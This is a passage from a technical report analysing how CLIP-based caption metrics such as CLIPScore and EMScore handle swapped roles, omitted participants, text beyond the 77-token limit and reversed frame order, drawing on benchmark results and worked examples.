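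SugarCrepe's object swaps also include more than role swaps. The elephant example swaps the looker and the thing looked at, which are two roles of one verb. Another pair changes "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" to "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches", which swaps the subjects of two different verbs.

### Swapping the participants of one verb

A test in *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the strict definition. It uses images from SWiG, each labelled with one of 504 verbs and the participants that fill the verb's roles. The test pairs a true caption generated from these labels with a false one generated after swapping the participants, so "A man shouts at a woman" becomes "A woman shouts at a man". *VALSE* calls this an actant swap, "actant" being another word for a participant.

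Three people checked each pair without knowing which caption was the original. Parcalabescu and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of the three chose the original, and not the foil, as an accurate description. Of 1,042 candidates, 949 passed.

| Model | Uses the image? | Actant swap | Replaced verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| CLIP, as tested by Parcalabescu and colleagues | Yes | 68.6% | 75.6% |
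| CLIPScore (ViT-B), as tested by Gomes and colleagues | Yes | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| CLIPScore (ViT-L), as tested by Gomes and colleagues | Yes | 62.6% | 85.2% |

The two papers' results for smaller CLIP models differ by nine points on swapped participants. The cause could be a different version of CLIP or the words "A photo depicts", which CLIPScore adds to each caption. In both papers, swapped participants are harder for CLIP than a replaced verb.

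GPT-2, a language model that has no access to the image, beats CLIP on the swaps by choosing the more predictable caption. Many of the false captions are absurd, such as "A ball throws a tennis player". A high score on VALSE is therefore weak evidence that a metric tracks roles, but CLIPScore's low score is more striking. CLIPScore makes little use of the image here and also misses many errors that a reader could catch from the wording alone.

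A high score on VALSE's actant swaps needs more cautious interpretation. SPECS, a CLIPScore variant for long captions, gets 80.0% on them but 58.8% on SugarCrepe's object swaps, where plausibility doesn't help identify the correct caption. The most likely explanation for the gap is that SPECS responds to odd wording.

Gomes and colleagues also list VALSE results for PAC-S and PAC-S++, but these are doubtful. The listed scores for both metrics are about 15 to 20 points below CLIPScore's on replaced nouns and verbs, which fits badly with the other tests, and some of the numbers may be in the wrong columns.

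### How much the verb counts

A caption's roles depend on its verb, so it matters how strongly CLIPScore responds to verbs. Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, tested this on imSitu, the image collection that SWiG builds on. They wrote a correct caption for each image from its labelled verb and roles. Then they changed only the verb, either to an implausible one chosen by GPT-4o or to a random one from imSitu's list. For example, "The man kneads clay at the garage" became "The man eats clay at the garage".

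| Caption | Mean cosine with the image | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verb | 0.274 | 0.035 |
| Implausible verb | 0.260 | 0.037 |
| Random verb | 0.262 | 0.038 |

The wrong verb lowers the cosine by about 0.014 on average. Yao and colleagues call the differences minimal and conclude that the other words in the caption dominate the score. The difference is also small compared with the normal variation between images. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correct caption for one image would score higher than a caption with an implausible verb for another image only about 61% of the time.

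This conclusion is too strong for two captions of the same image, because much of the variation in the table comes from differences between images, which cancel when the image stays the same. That is how CLIPScore can rank 82.3% of VALSE's replaced verbs correctly even though a wrong verb barely changes the average. CLIPScore responds to what is happening in a picture, but much less to who is doing it.

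Yao and colleagues changed verbs but left the participants in place, so their experiment does not measure role swaps directly. They also used CLIPScore on single verbs, ranking all 504 for each image. The labelled verb came first about 25% of the time and was in the top five less than half the time. Some misses are not errors, because either "teaching" or "drawing" can fairly describe a picture of a teacher at a blackboard.

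### Winoground's three scores

*Winoground* (2022) introduced a test of 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, and each is true of one image. In one item, the captions are "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people".

Let s₁₂ be the score of image 1 with caption 2, and so on, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. An item can pass in three ways:

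$$\begin{aligned}\text{Text:}\quad & s_{11}>s_{12}\ \text{ and }\ s_{22}>s_{21}\\ \text{Image:}\quad & s_{11}>s_{21}\ \text{ and }\ s_{22}>s_{12}\\ \text{Group:}\quad & \text{both Text and Image}\end{aligned}$$

The Text Score is the percentage of items in which each image gives its own caption the higher score. The Image Score is the percentage in which each caption gets its higher score with its own image. (The names need care, because *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses them the other way round.)

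With random scores, Text and Image would each pass a quarter of the time, since each consists of two independent comparisons. Group requires the two correct pairs to have the two highest of the four scores. This holds for 4 of the 24 possible orders, so Group would pass one time in six.

| Metric (ViT-B) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIPScore | 35.5% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
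| PAC-S | 27.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| PAC-S++ | 31.8% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

On Winoground, CLIPScore's Text Score is clearly above the 25% expected by chance, but PAC-S's 27.0% is too close to chance to tell whether it does better. Gomes and colleagues, who tested the metrics, say that many encoder-based models fail to beat chance on Winoground, which is true of the Group score. Newer dual encoders have only slightly higher Text Scores than CLIPScore. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 38.75% for the largest SigLIP 2 model.

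The Text score is the one that matters for grading captions, because it tests whether a metric can identify which caption best fits a given picture. The Image score tests whether it can identify which picture best fits a given caption, as in an image search. The Text score is still stricter than the pairwise accuracy in the other tests, because an item fails if either of its two rankings is wrong.

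An item can pass Text but fail Group. In a hypothetical pair of photographs, the first shows a woman handing a boy an umbrella, and the second shows the boy handing it to the woman, but with the umbrella half out of the frame.

| Photograph | "A woman hands a boy an umbrella" | "A boy hands a woman an umbrella" |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the woman gives | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2: the boy gives | 0.27 | 0.28 |

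Each photograph scores higher with its own caption, so Text passes. But both captions score higher with photograph 1, where the umbrella is easier to see, so Image and Group fail. This happens most of the time when the differences between photographs are larger than the differences between captions. A Group Score below chance therefore doesn't mean that the metric systematically gives higher scores to the wrong captions.

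### Removing what the two captions share

Anudeep and Poddar developed a method called mean-erasure to measure how much of the Group failure comes from such differences between images. It removes from each image's vector the part that points towards the average of the two captions' vectors.

As before, v is the image's vector, m = (c₁ + c₂)/2 is the mean of the two caption vectors, and Δ = (c₁ − c₂)/2 is half their difference. With m̂ for m scaled to length 1, the new image vector is

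$$v' = v-(v\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m$$

The method then scales v′ to length 1 and computes the cosines as usual. To see that this can't change which caption ranks higher for an image, recall that m and Δ are at right angles when both captions have length 1:

$$m\cdot\Delta=\tfrac14\left(\lVert c_1\rVert^2-\lVert c_2\rVert^2\right)=0$$

Removing the part of v along m therefore leaves its product with Δ as it was, v′·Δ = v·Δ. The gap between the two captions' new scores is

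$$\frac{v'\cdot c_1-v'\cdot c_2}{\lVert v'\rVert}=\frac{2\,v\cdot\Delta}{\lVert v'\rVert}$$

The original gap was 2v·Δ. Dividing by a positive length can't change its sign, so the same caption comes first.

The comparison between images does change. Because v′ has no component along m, its products with the captions are v·Δ for c₁ and −v·Δ for c₂. In the example, each photograph now scores about 0.005 with its own caption and about −0.005 with the other. Each caption therefore scores higher with the right photograph, and the item passes Group. The same is true of every item that passes Text, so after mean-erasure the Group Score equals the original Text Score.

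For CLIP ViT-B/32, this raises the Group Score from 9% (36 items) to 31% (124 items). Four other CLIP and SigLIP models gain between 21 and 27 points. (Gomes and colleagues' Text Score for the same CLIP model is slightly higher, at 35.5%, perhaps because CLIPScore adds words to the caption.) The caption rankings have not changed, so the original Group Score made CLIP look much worse at ranking captions than it is.

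The remaining failures do concern captions. In 276 of the 400 items (69%), CLIP gives the wrong caption the higher score for at least one image. In Anudeep and Poddar's figures, the two correct scores add up to more than the two wrong ones in 258 items. CLIP can't have ranked the wrong caption first for both images in any of these, so that happens in at most 142 items. In at least 134 items, then, CLIP ranks the captions correctly for only one image, which means that the same caption scores higher with both images. These figures imply that CLIP ranks the captions correctly for between 48% and 66% of individual images, a range that includes its 61% on SugarCrepe.

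The failures vary with the kind of change:

| What the captions exchange | Items | Text Score, CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 141 | 35.5% |
| Relations | 233 | 22.7% |
| Both | 26 | 80.8% |

These labels don't isolate role swaps. An item about which person kisses the other is labeled under relations, but an item about whether a plant harms another organism or is harmed by it is labeled under objects. Other items concern things such as the numbers of skiers and snowboarders.

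Mean-erasure does not fix CLIPScore. It doesn't change how captions rank for any image, and it needs both candidate captions, but often there is only one caption to score. When Anudeep and Poddar used the mean of an unrelated pair of captions instead, the Text Score fell from 31% to 24%.

Score differences between images also matter when a fixed cut-off is applied. In the umbrella example, the false caption of photograph 1 scores 0.30 and the true caption of photograph 2 scores 0.28. A filter that keeps captions scoring above 0.29 would keep the false caption and discard the true one, even though CLIP scores the true caption higher than the false one for each photograph.

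### The wrong person in a video

In *VELOCITI*, Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a video test from semantic role labels, which record who does what to whom, with what and where. The labels come from VidSitu, a collection of ten-second movie clips, each divided into five two-second events. A language model turned an event's labels into a true caption, and people checked all the test pairs.

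For one clip, the true caption describes a man in grey pants who spins on one leg near a parking lot. Saravanan and colleagues made two kinds of false caption by replacing him with either a "warrior in brown", who isn't in the clip, or the man with a black hat, who is in the clip but does something else. In a third test, they kept the person and substituted an action that someone else performs in the clip.

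They tested three dual encoders that average the vectors of a video's frames. SigLIP and NegCLIP are image models, while ViFi-CLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to video. VERA, a model that judges plausibility from text alone, shows how far the wording gives the answer away. The figures are pairwise accuracies:

| Model | Caption of another clip | Person absent from the clip | Person present in the clip | Another person's action |
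|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA (text only) | 50.9% | 58.4% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP | 95.3% | 79.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| ViFi-CLIP | 93.7% | 82.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| NegCLIP | 93.4% | 83.5% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

The models usually detect when a false caption names someone who is not in the clip. When it names someone who is in the clip, their accuracy falls by 24 to 28 points, to only slightly above that of the text-only model. Both tests use the same kind of true caption and the same kind of edit, so the drop is good evidence that the models mostly detect who is present rather than who performs the action.

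NegCLIP got only 55.3% here, even though its training included captions with swapped nouns. It got 81% on the relation part of ARO, where many foils are implausible. Saravanan and colleagues also tested whether models can recognize that the person doing one thing also does another. SigLIP and NegCLIP both got 50.4%, and VERA got 63.7% without the video.

These false captions replace the person who acted with someone from another event, so they are not strict role swaps. A strict swap keeps the same people in the caption, which gives a metric even less information for detecting the error. However, the man with the black hat may be visible in only part of the clip, and averaging the frames loses that information.

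### EMScore and role swaps

No published study appears to test EMScore on role swaps. Shi and colleagues' test, ActivityNet-FOIL, replaces visual concepts, and Liu and Wan use its 1,900 pairs to compare EMScore with their own metric, FactVC. *Advancing Reference-free Evaluation of Video Captions with Factual Analysis* (2025) states that EMScore often fails to detect factual inaccuracies, but its criticism concerns wrong objects and actions. EMScore's 89.5% on ActivityNet-FOIL therefore does not indicate how it would handle a role swap such as "A boy hands a woman an umbrella".

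The VELOCITI results are the closest substitute for a direct test of EMScore's coarse half. Like the CLIP models that Saravanan and colleagues tested, that half averages the frames and compares the result with one vector for the caption. It uses a different CLIP model but is unlikely to do much better.

The effect of a role swap on the fine part is harder to predict. The swap leaves the caption's words and their idf weights unchanged, so the score can change only because context affects the word vectors. But the fine part compares each word with the frame that matches it best, and the formula doesn't require the giver and the act of giving to match the same frame. "Boy" can match a frame in which the boy stands alone, while "hands" matches one in which the woman holds out the umbrella.

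VidSitu's labels would allow a direct test. One could swap the agent and the recipient in each caption, remove the clips in which the reverse also happens, and count how often EMScore ranks the original first. EMScore's two parts should be scored separately, because averaging them could hide a small gain from matching single words.

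## Omitted participants and events

The caption "A woman hands over an umbrella" contains no false word for a metric to mark as wrong. To detect that the boy is missing, a metric would need a list of what the caption should mention. CLIPScore, EMScore and PAC-S have no such list. They compare the caption only with the image or video, which shows the boy but also the pavement, and every caption leaves out most of what is visible. *CapProbe* (2026), which tests captions with many questions about a scene, criticizes embedding metrics for giving a single number that can't show which aspects of a caption are right or wrong.

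### Incomplete and misleading captions

Kasai and colleagues had raters score precision (whether what a caption says is true) separately from recall (whether it says what matters). They often found it useful to ask what picture a caption would lead a reader to imagine. For example, a caption need not mention that a double-decker bus is red, because readers will imagine a red one anyway.

Two of their examples have the same scores but very different effects on a reader. "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" gets 5 for precision but 3 for recall because it leaves out a rainbow. "A young boy wearing a tie standing in front of a lamp" also gets 5 and 3, but it leaves out that the boy is shirtless. The first caption gives an accurate but incomplete picture, while a reader of the second will almost certainly imagine a shirt. So even a separate recall score doesn't distinguish a harmless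 omission from a misleading one.

A caption of the umbrella clip can also mislead by omission. "A boy opens an umbrella" is true, but it leaves out the woman who handed him the umbrella and so suggests that it was his.

### How CLIPScore responds to missing details

CLIPScore does respond to coverage. In the ratings by Kasai and colleagues, it correlates more strongly with recall (0.28) than with precision (0.17), while all the reference-based metrics they tested correlate more strongly with precision. CLIPScore's stronger correlation with recall fits the earlier finding that it rises with the number of real objects a caption names.

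However, a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in recall. The averages for whole captioning systems also show that CLIPScore can miss a large difference in coverage:

| Captions | Precision | Recall | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large (best machine) | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.784 |
| Up-Down (weakest machine) | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.746 |

Human captions beat the best machine's captions by about as much as those beat the weakest machine's, in both precision and recall. But CLIPScore rises by only 0.007 from the best machine to humans, compared with 0.038 from the weakest machine to the best. The score seems to fall more when a caption omits common, prominent things than when it omits the further details that people add.

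A direct test would delete participants from true captions and measure how the scores change. No such experiment appears to have been published for EMScore or PAC-S. The closest test of CLIP is in *SPECS* (2025), which introduced the CLIPScore variant for long captions. It divides captions into "detail units", phrases that each add something visible, and rebuilds each caption one unit at a time. It then counts how often a correct unit raises the caption's cosine similarity with the image and how often a unit from another image's caption lowers it. *SPECS* trained a model called SPEC for this purpose.

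| Model | Correct detail raises the cosine | Wrong detail lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| SigLIP | 58.6% | 76.3% |
| NegCLIP | 55.0% | 78.8% |
| SPEC | 95.4% | 90.4% |

The first column is also a deletion test when read in reverse. Removing the last true detail from a caption fails to lower CLIP's cosine 37% of the time. Some of these details are minor, such as the fringed edges of a blanket, so the rate could be lower for a verb's participants. NegCLIP's cosine is more likely than CLIP's to fall when a detail is added, whether the detail is right or wrong. Much of NegCLIP's apparent gain in spotting wrong details may therefore come from lower scores for added text in general.

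A captioner can leave out an uncertain detail or guess it. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested which of these CLIP scores higher. They added one plausible but false detail to a short, correct description, such as "a log", and checked by hand that the detail was false of the image. The CLIP model that CLIPScore uses scored the short, true description higher in only 34.0% of 509 pairs from COCO. The figure was 40.2% when the added detail was a thing with its attributes and 27.8% when it was a relation.

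CLIPScore does better on SugarCrepe, where it ranks the true caption above one with an added object 87.3% of the time. SugarCrepe starts with a whole caption and adds something that isn't in the picture, whereas many of the false additions that Kargi and colleagues used name something that is. If elephants are standing near the log, "elephants away from the log" gets the relation wrong but also mentions the elephants. In the simple model from the section on invented objects, naming one of three things in a picture gives a cosine of 0.577 and naming two gives 0.816, while the relation between them has no effect. The false description names more of what is in the picture, and this affects CLIP's score more than the error does.

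Kargi and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning CLIP to score each correct phrase of a caption above a slightly altered false version. Their model, CS-CLIP, ranked the short, true description first in 76.4% of the pairs. A model could achieve this by always preferring shorter text, so they also checked whether CS-CLIP ranked the short description below a version with a correct detail added and above a version with a false one added. It did both in 58.2% of the COCO cases.

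### EMScore's recall covers frames

EMScore's recall is the average cosine between each frame and its closest caption token. A frame that shows a woman, a boy and an umbrella needs only one token that matches it well. If "woman" does, the formula doesn't require a token that matches the boy. Recall can therefore miss omissions, although Shi and colleagues say it evaluates whether a caption describes the video "without omission".

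The end-of-sentence token makes this worse, because it stands for the whole caption and can be the closest token to every frame. In the earlier two-frame example, it was the closest token to both frames, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.29. The next table shows what happens when we delete "boy" from that caption and keep the other vectors the same.

| | With "boy" | Without "boy" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.280 | 0.290 |
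| Recall | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| F1 (fine score) | 0.287 | 0.292 |
| Coarse score | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| EMScore | 0.299 | 0.302 |

Precision averages the three tokens' cosines, so removing "boy", which had the lowest, raises it. Recall stays the same because "boy" wasn't the closest token to either frame. Without the end-of-sentence token, recall would have fallen from 0.27 to 0.24, since "boy" matched the second frame better than "woman" did.

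In a real encoder, deleting "boy" would also change the sentence vector, so this example shows that an omission can raise EMScore but not how often it does. If the deletion lowered the sentence's cosine with each frame by only a little more than 0.003, the full caption would score higher again. Whether EMScore penalizes an omission may therefore depend mainly on the sentence vector, which CLIPScore also uses.

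One example in *InfoMetIC* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the end-of-sentence token could very often be the one closest to the image. They computed the similarity between a photograph and every token in a caption about a man in a red helmet riding a small moped along a dirt road. The end-of-sentence token scored 32.62, and the full stop was next at 26.1. "Man" scored only 13.45, less than one of the occurrences of "a". Each token's vector draws on the tokens before it, so later tokens contain more of the caption, and CLIP's training matched only the end-of-sentence token with images.

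When the end-of-sentence token is the closest to every frame, recall is just a rescaled version of the coarse score:

$$R=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf f_X\cdot\mathbf f_v=\Bigl\lVert\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf f_v\Bigr\rVert\;\text{EMScore}_c$$

The factor in front depends only on the video. In the example it is 0.949, and 0.949 × 0.311 gives the recall of 0.295. Recall therefore ranks captions of the same video exactly as the coarse score does, so it adds no information about what they leave out. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Recall alone has a rank correlation of 0.2263 with their human ratings of video captions, compared with 0.2269 for the coarse score and 0.1843 for precision. This isn't proof, since two different scores can have the same correlation with a third.

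Recall is more likely to detect a missing event than a missing participant, because an event can have frames of its own. If the second half of a video shows a kitchen and the caption describes only the umbrella, the kitchen frames may not match any token well. But adding the kitchen to the caption also changes the sentence vector, which might then match the umbrella frames less well. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger. The same applies to PAC-S for video.

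### Training CLIP to reward detail

The SPEC model in the table above comes from training that rewards correct additions directly. Let c be part of a caption of image i, and c + d the same text with one more correct detail. The loss for correct details is

$$L_{\text{pos}}=\frac1N\sum\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(i,c)-\cos(i,c+d)+\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where ε is the average amount by which the correct details in the current batch raise the cosine. A detail adds nothing to the loss once it raises the cosine by at least this average. A second loss does the reverse for wrong details, and the usual contrastive loss continues alongside both. *SPECS* started from a version of LongCLIP and trained it on long, machine-written captions that average 143 tokens.

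The resulting metric correlates much better with human ratings of long captions. Across five captions for each of 100 images, the correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for CLIPScore and 0.15 for PAC-S. But *SPECS* recommends ordinary CLIP for captions of under 60 tokens, and every caption of the umbrella clip in this report is that short.

The training also explains why SPECS did so badly on SugarCrepe's added objects. The loss for correct details has ten times the weight of the loss for wrong ones. The wrong details come from captions of other images, and the training shuffles their words in 90% of cases. So the model learns to reject irrelevant or garbled additions, but it trains on few invented objects that would fit the scene.

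The gain in specificity comes with worse performance on other tasks. On COCO, the share of images for which the model finds a correct caption fell from 52.4% to 4.5%. *SPECS* attributes this drop to captions whose vectors lie close to those of many different images. This problem may matter little when comparing captions of one image, but it makes a fixed cut-off score risky.

### Scoring the regions a caption leaves out

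SPECS still gives only one number. Hu and colleagues designed InfoMetIC in 2023 to report which words are wrong and which parts of the image the caption doesn't mention. An object detector proposes 100 regions, and clustering reduces them to 20. CLIP encodes each region and each word separately, and further layers combine the two sets. The model distributes a total weight of 1 over the regions and an extra "null" entry for text that matches nothing. A region with a weight of 0.1 or less counts as unmentioned.

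For the recall score, InfoMetIC averages the region vectors using these weights and compares the result with CLIP's vector for the whole image. The closer they are, the higher the recall. "A very large sheep is standing" gets 1.66. Adding "under clouds" raises this to 2.60, while adding "in the grass" raises it to 3.80. Hu and colleagues explain that the grass is more salient, but salience here is measured against CLIP's own image vector. If that vector contains little information about the boy, leaving him out will barely lower the recall score.

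InfoMetIC's recall score has a correlation of 0.32 with the human recall ratings by Kasai and colleagues, only slightly above CLIPScore's 0.28. In a separate test on 700 captions, the full metric classified image regions as mentioned or unmentioned with 75% accuracy, compared with 73% for a version without the extra layers or training. For identifying wrong words, the full metric scored 80% and the simpler version 33%, so the extra layers and training helped far more with false statements than with omissions.

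InfoMetIC needs no references to score a caption, but it learned to judge coverage from human captions. Its training used annotations that link phrases in those captions to regions of the image. It also used groups of captions for the same image, treating the one with the most content words as having the best recall.

### Checking captions against a list

Recent video benchmarks instead measure omission by comparing a caption with a prepared account of the video. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARGUS* that a model can avoid every falsehood by producing an empty caption, so a hallucination score means little without a measure of completeness. They collected 500 videos averaging about 26 seconds, with human descriptions averaging 477 words.

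GPT-4o measures hallucination by checking whether each sentence of a model's caption follows from the human description, and omission by checking whether each sentence of the human description follows from the caption. Both costs include a penalty for events in the wrong order and are percentages of the worst possible cost. Of the 23 models tested, Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, but its omission cost was about 60%. A preference-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a similar hallucination cost of 45%, but its omission cost was 85%. Across all the models, the two costs had a correlation of 0.65, so models that hallucinate more also tend to omit more.

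These percentages depend heavily on the human descriptions. If a caption truthfully mentions a dog that the description leaves out, ARGUS counts the sentence as a hallucination, because it doesn't follow from the description. If the description says that a woman in a red coat hands a boy an umbrella and the caption leaves out only the coat, ARGUS counts the whole sentence as omitted, because the caption doesn't imply it. With descriptions of 477 words, some of the omissions that ARGUS counts must come from harmless brevity.

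Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, created events that a complete caption could hardly ignore. They inserted a clip from one video into another, using 1,000 videos, three levels of similarity and three positions, for a total of 9,000 combinations. Each inserted clip was between an eighth and a half as long as the video that received it. A language model then compared the events in each caption with a list of the events in the video. This table shows the average share of events for four of the models:

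| Model | False events in the caption | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 22.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| Video-LLaVA | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

GPT-4o reports fewer false events than Qwen2.5-VL but omits more of the inserted ones, a difference that a single score would hide.

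Lee and colleagues argue that models omit the inserted events to keep the story coherent. Their evidence is that LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted 68.4% of the inserted clips' events when given the clips alone and 83.0% when the clips were part of a longer video. But the model received eight frames of each clip when it was shown alone and only one when it was part of the longer video. The reduction in frames alone could explain the increase in omissions.

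The combined videos could also provide the missing test of EMScore. One could score a full description of each video, score it again without the sentence about the inserted clip, and count how often the full description scores higher.

ARGUS takes its list from human descriptions, and NOAH takes its list from human event annotations to which Gemini added detail. In *VCapsBench* (2025), models wrote most of the list and people corrected it. The benchmark has 109,796 questions about 5,677 videos, and a language model tries to answer them from the caption alone. A question it can't answer counts against coverage, and a wrong answer counts against accuracy. GPT-4o's captions gave wrong answers to 15.9% of the questions they covered, and LLaVA-Video-7B's to 17.5%. The published figures imply that GPT-4o's captions covered about 75% of all questions and LLaVA-Video-7B's about 55%. Nearly all of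 the difference between these two models is therefore in how much they leave out.

### Deciding what a caption should mention

A reference-free method can find things in an image that a caption doesn't mention, but it also needs a way to determine which of them matter. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) proposes CLIP-Recall, which cuts the image into crops of objects and surroundings and measures how well the embeddings of the caption's parts can reproduce those of the crops. The crops therefore determine what the caption is expected to mention, which can include the pavement as well as a boy.

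Kasai and colleagues asked what picture a caption brings to mind. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) takes a similar approach, generating an image from the caption and comparing it with the original. For the man with a tie and no shirt, the generator would probably add a shirt, and the comparison could reveal the misleading omission. But the generator must fill in whatever the caption leaves open, so the two images will also differ in many ways that don't matter.

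The details a caption should include also depend on its use. Someone looking for a lost umbrella needs to know its colour, which is irrelevant to someone searching for a scene. The image alone doesn't show which details a reader needs, so a metric must be given either a stated purpose or a standard learned from people's choices.

A caption's verbs can partly show what it omits, without a human caption for comparison. "Hands" requires a giver, a recipient and a thing given, so a program could detect that "A woman hands over an umbrella" lacks a recipient and check whether the video shows one. This works only for events that the caption mentions, because a caption that leaves out the handover has no verb for the program to check.

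## Errors that cannot change the score: text past the length limit and the order of frames

A role swap or an omission usually changes a caption's score a little, and whether the change goes the right way depends on what CLIP has learned. In two cases the score can't change, whatever CLIP has learned. CLIP's text encoder cuts off long captions, so an error after the cutoff has no effect. EMScore gives any caption the same score for a clip and for that clip played backwards.

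### Text after token 77

CLIP's text encoder adds a vector to each token to mark its position, and OpenAI trained only 77 of these vectors, so metric software cuts off the rest of a longer caption. The start and end tokens take up two of the 77 places, and the words "A photo depicts", which CLIPScore puts before every caption, take up three more. That leaves 72 tokens, or around 60 words, for the caption.

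If two captions differ only after the cut, the encoder receives the same text for both, so they get the same CLIPScore for every image. PAC-S and PAC-S++ also score the two captions the same, because they retrain parts of CLIP but keep the 77 positions. So does EMScore, whose word matching uses only the tokens before the cut. A captioner could describe a street accurately for 60 words and then invent a fire without lowering its score. Another 60 words of correct detail would not raise the score either.

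LongCapVLCP, a long-caption benchmark by Gomes and colleagues, tests metrics on such late errors. GPT-4o added five types of error to detailed captions from ImageInWords and DOCCI: swapped participants, wrong actions, wrong counts, wrong nouns or adjectives, and wrong spatial relations. These captions make up 2,333 pairs, and all the errors come after token 77. A sixth type, misquoted text from signs and labels in the picture, uses 597 pairs from TextCaps, where the errors can come anywhere in the caption.

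On the 2,333 pairs with late errors, CLIPScore, PAC-S and PAC-S++ all have an accuracy of 0.0% and an AUC of 50. The accuracy is zero because the true and false captions always tie, and the benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the true caption scores strictly higher. The ties also make the two sets of scores identical, so the AUC is exactly 50. A metric that always scored the false caption higher would also have zero accuracy, but its AUC would be below 50.

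CLIPScore's accuracy on the whole benchmark is 16.7%, which comes entirely from the sixth type of error. That type makes up about a fifth of the pairs, and CLIPScore gets 81.7% of those 597 right.

### What a longer window changes

CLIP makes little use of later text even within its length limit. In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang et al. (2024) gave CLIP increasingly long opening sections of detailed captions for 200 similar city scenes and measured how often it found the right image. Its accuracy rose only slowly after about 20 tokens. The later text did contain useful information, since their own model kept improving as the text got longer. They attribute CLIP's weakness to its training texts, which were mostly short and so gave the later position vectors little training.

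Zhang and colleagues' model, LongCLIP, keeps CLIP's first 20 position vectors and stretches the other 57 into 228 by interpolating between them. This gives 20 + (77 − 20) × 4 = 248 positions (*FineLIP*, 2025). They then fine-tuned the model on about a million images with long captions. Fine-tuning with the simplest method, which stretches all the positions equally, lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures by 13.1%. To avoid such losses, they also trained the model to match a simplified version of each image vector with a short summary caption.

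With LongCLIP in place of CLIP, CLIPScore can respond to the late errors in LongCapVLCP. Its accuracy is 66.7% with the smaller model and 69.2% with the larger one, but it depends heavily on the type of error:

| Late error | Pairs | LongCLIP (ViT-B) | LongCLIP (ViT-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns or adjectives | 464 | 81.7% | 86.4% |
| Spatial relations | 461 | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| Actions | 438 | 67.6% | 65.1% |
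| Counts | 531 | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Swapped participants | 439 | 56.7% | 58.8% |

The longer window removes the ties, but CLIPScore still has the weaknesses it shows on short captions. Swapped participants are again the hardest type of error to detect, even though Gomes and colleagues asked GPT-4o for incoherent swaps such as "The table sits on the boy". The AUC is only about 54 for both models, so a fixed cut-off would barely separate true captions from false ones.

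LongCLIP also has a limit, 248 tokens, so two captions that differ only after that point still get the same score. The longest caption in LongCapVLCP has 525 words, so some of LongCLIP's failures may also be ties. *β-CLIP* (2025) describes TULIP, a model that encodes relative instead of absolute positions and can be fine-tuned for texts of any length.

Another way around the limit is to split a long caption into sentences, score each one against the whole image or video, and average the results. No text is lost, but an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The caption "A woman hands a boy an umbrella. The boy opens the umbrella." would get the same score with its sentences reversed, so errors in the order of a video's events don't change the score. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their FOIL test by scoring each sentence against its own segment of the video, but that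 requires time stamps.

### Why EMScore ignores the order of frames

EMScore's encoder processes each frame separately, so a frame has the same vector wherever it appears in the clip. Let π be any reordering of the frames, such as a reversal. For every token x,

$$\sum_i \mathbf f_{v_{\pi(i)}}=\sum_i \mathbf f_{v_i},\qquad \max_i\,\mathbf f_x\cdot\mathbf f_{v_{\pi(i)}}=\max_i\,\mathbf f_x\cdot\mathbf f_{v_i}$$

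The first equation shows that the video's average vector stays the same, so the coarse score does too. The second shows that each token keeps its highest similarity, and the idf weights don't depend on the video, so precision is unchanged. Recall is also unchanged, because each frame keeps its closest token and the average over frames has the same terms in a different order. EMScore is therefore the same for the original and reordered clips, whatever the caption. The proof doesn't depend on the encoder's training, so it also covers PAC-S for video.

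In practice, rounding can change the last digits of the score. A program that samples only some of the frames may also pick different ones from the reversed clip, but the resulting difference in score doesn't measure direction.

Suppose that a clip shows a door opening, so that its reversal shows the door closing. The scores could look like this:

| Caption | Door opens | Same clip reversed |
|---|---|---|
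| "A person opens a door" | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| "A person closes a door" | 0.284 | 0.284 |

EMScore ranks "opens" first for both clips, which is correct only for the first. If the numbers in the two rows were swapped, it would be correct only for the second. If all four numbers were equal, it would tie on both clips. Its accuracy over any collection of such pairs is therefore exactly 50%, or lower if ties count as failures. The same applies to clips of a ball rising or falling, or of a camera zooming in or out.

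EMScore can't detect repetition either. Playing a clip three times triples the sum of the frame vectors, but scaling the sum to length 1 cancels this, and the other steps use only maxima and averages, which repetition doesn't change. A video of a man jumping once and the same video looped to show three jumps therefore get the same score for any caption.

### The order of words still matters

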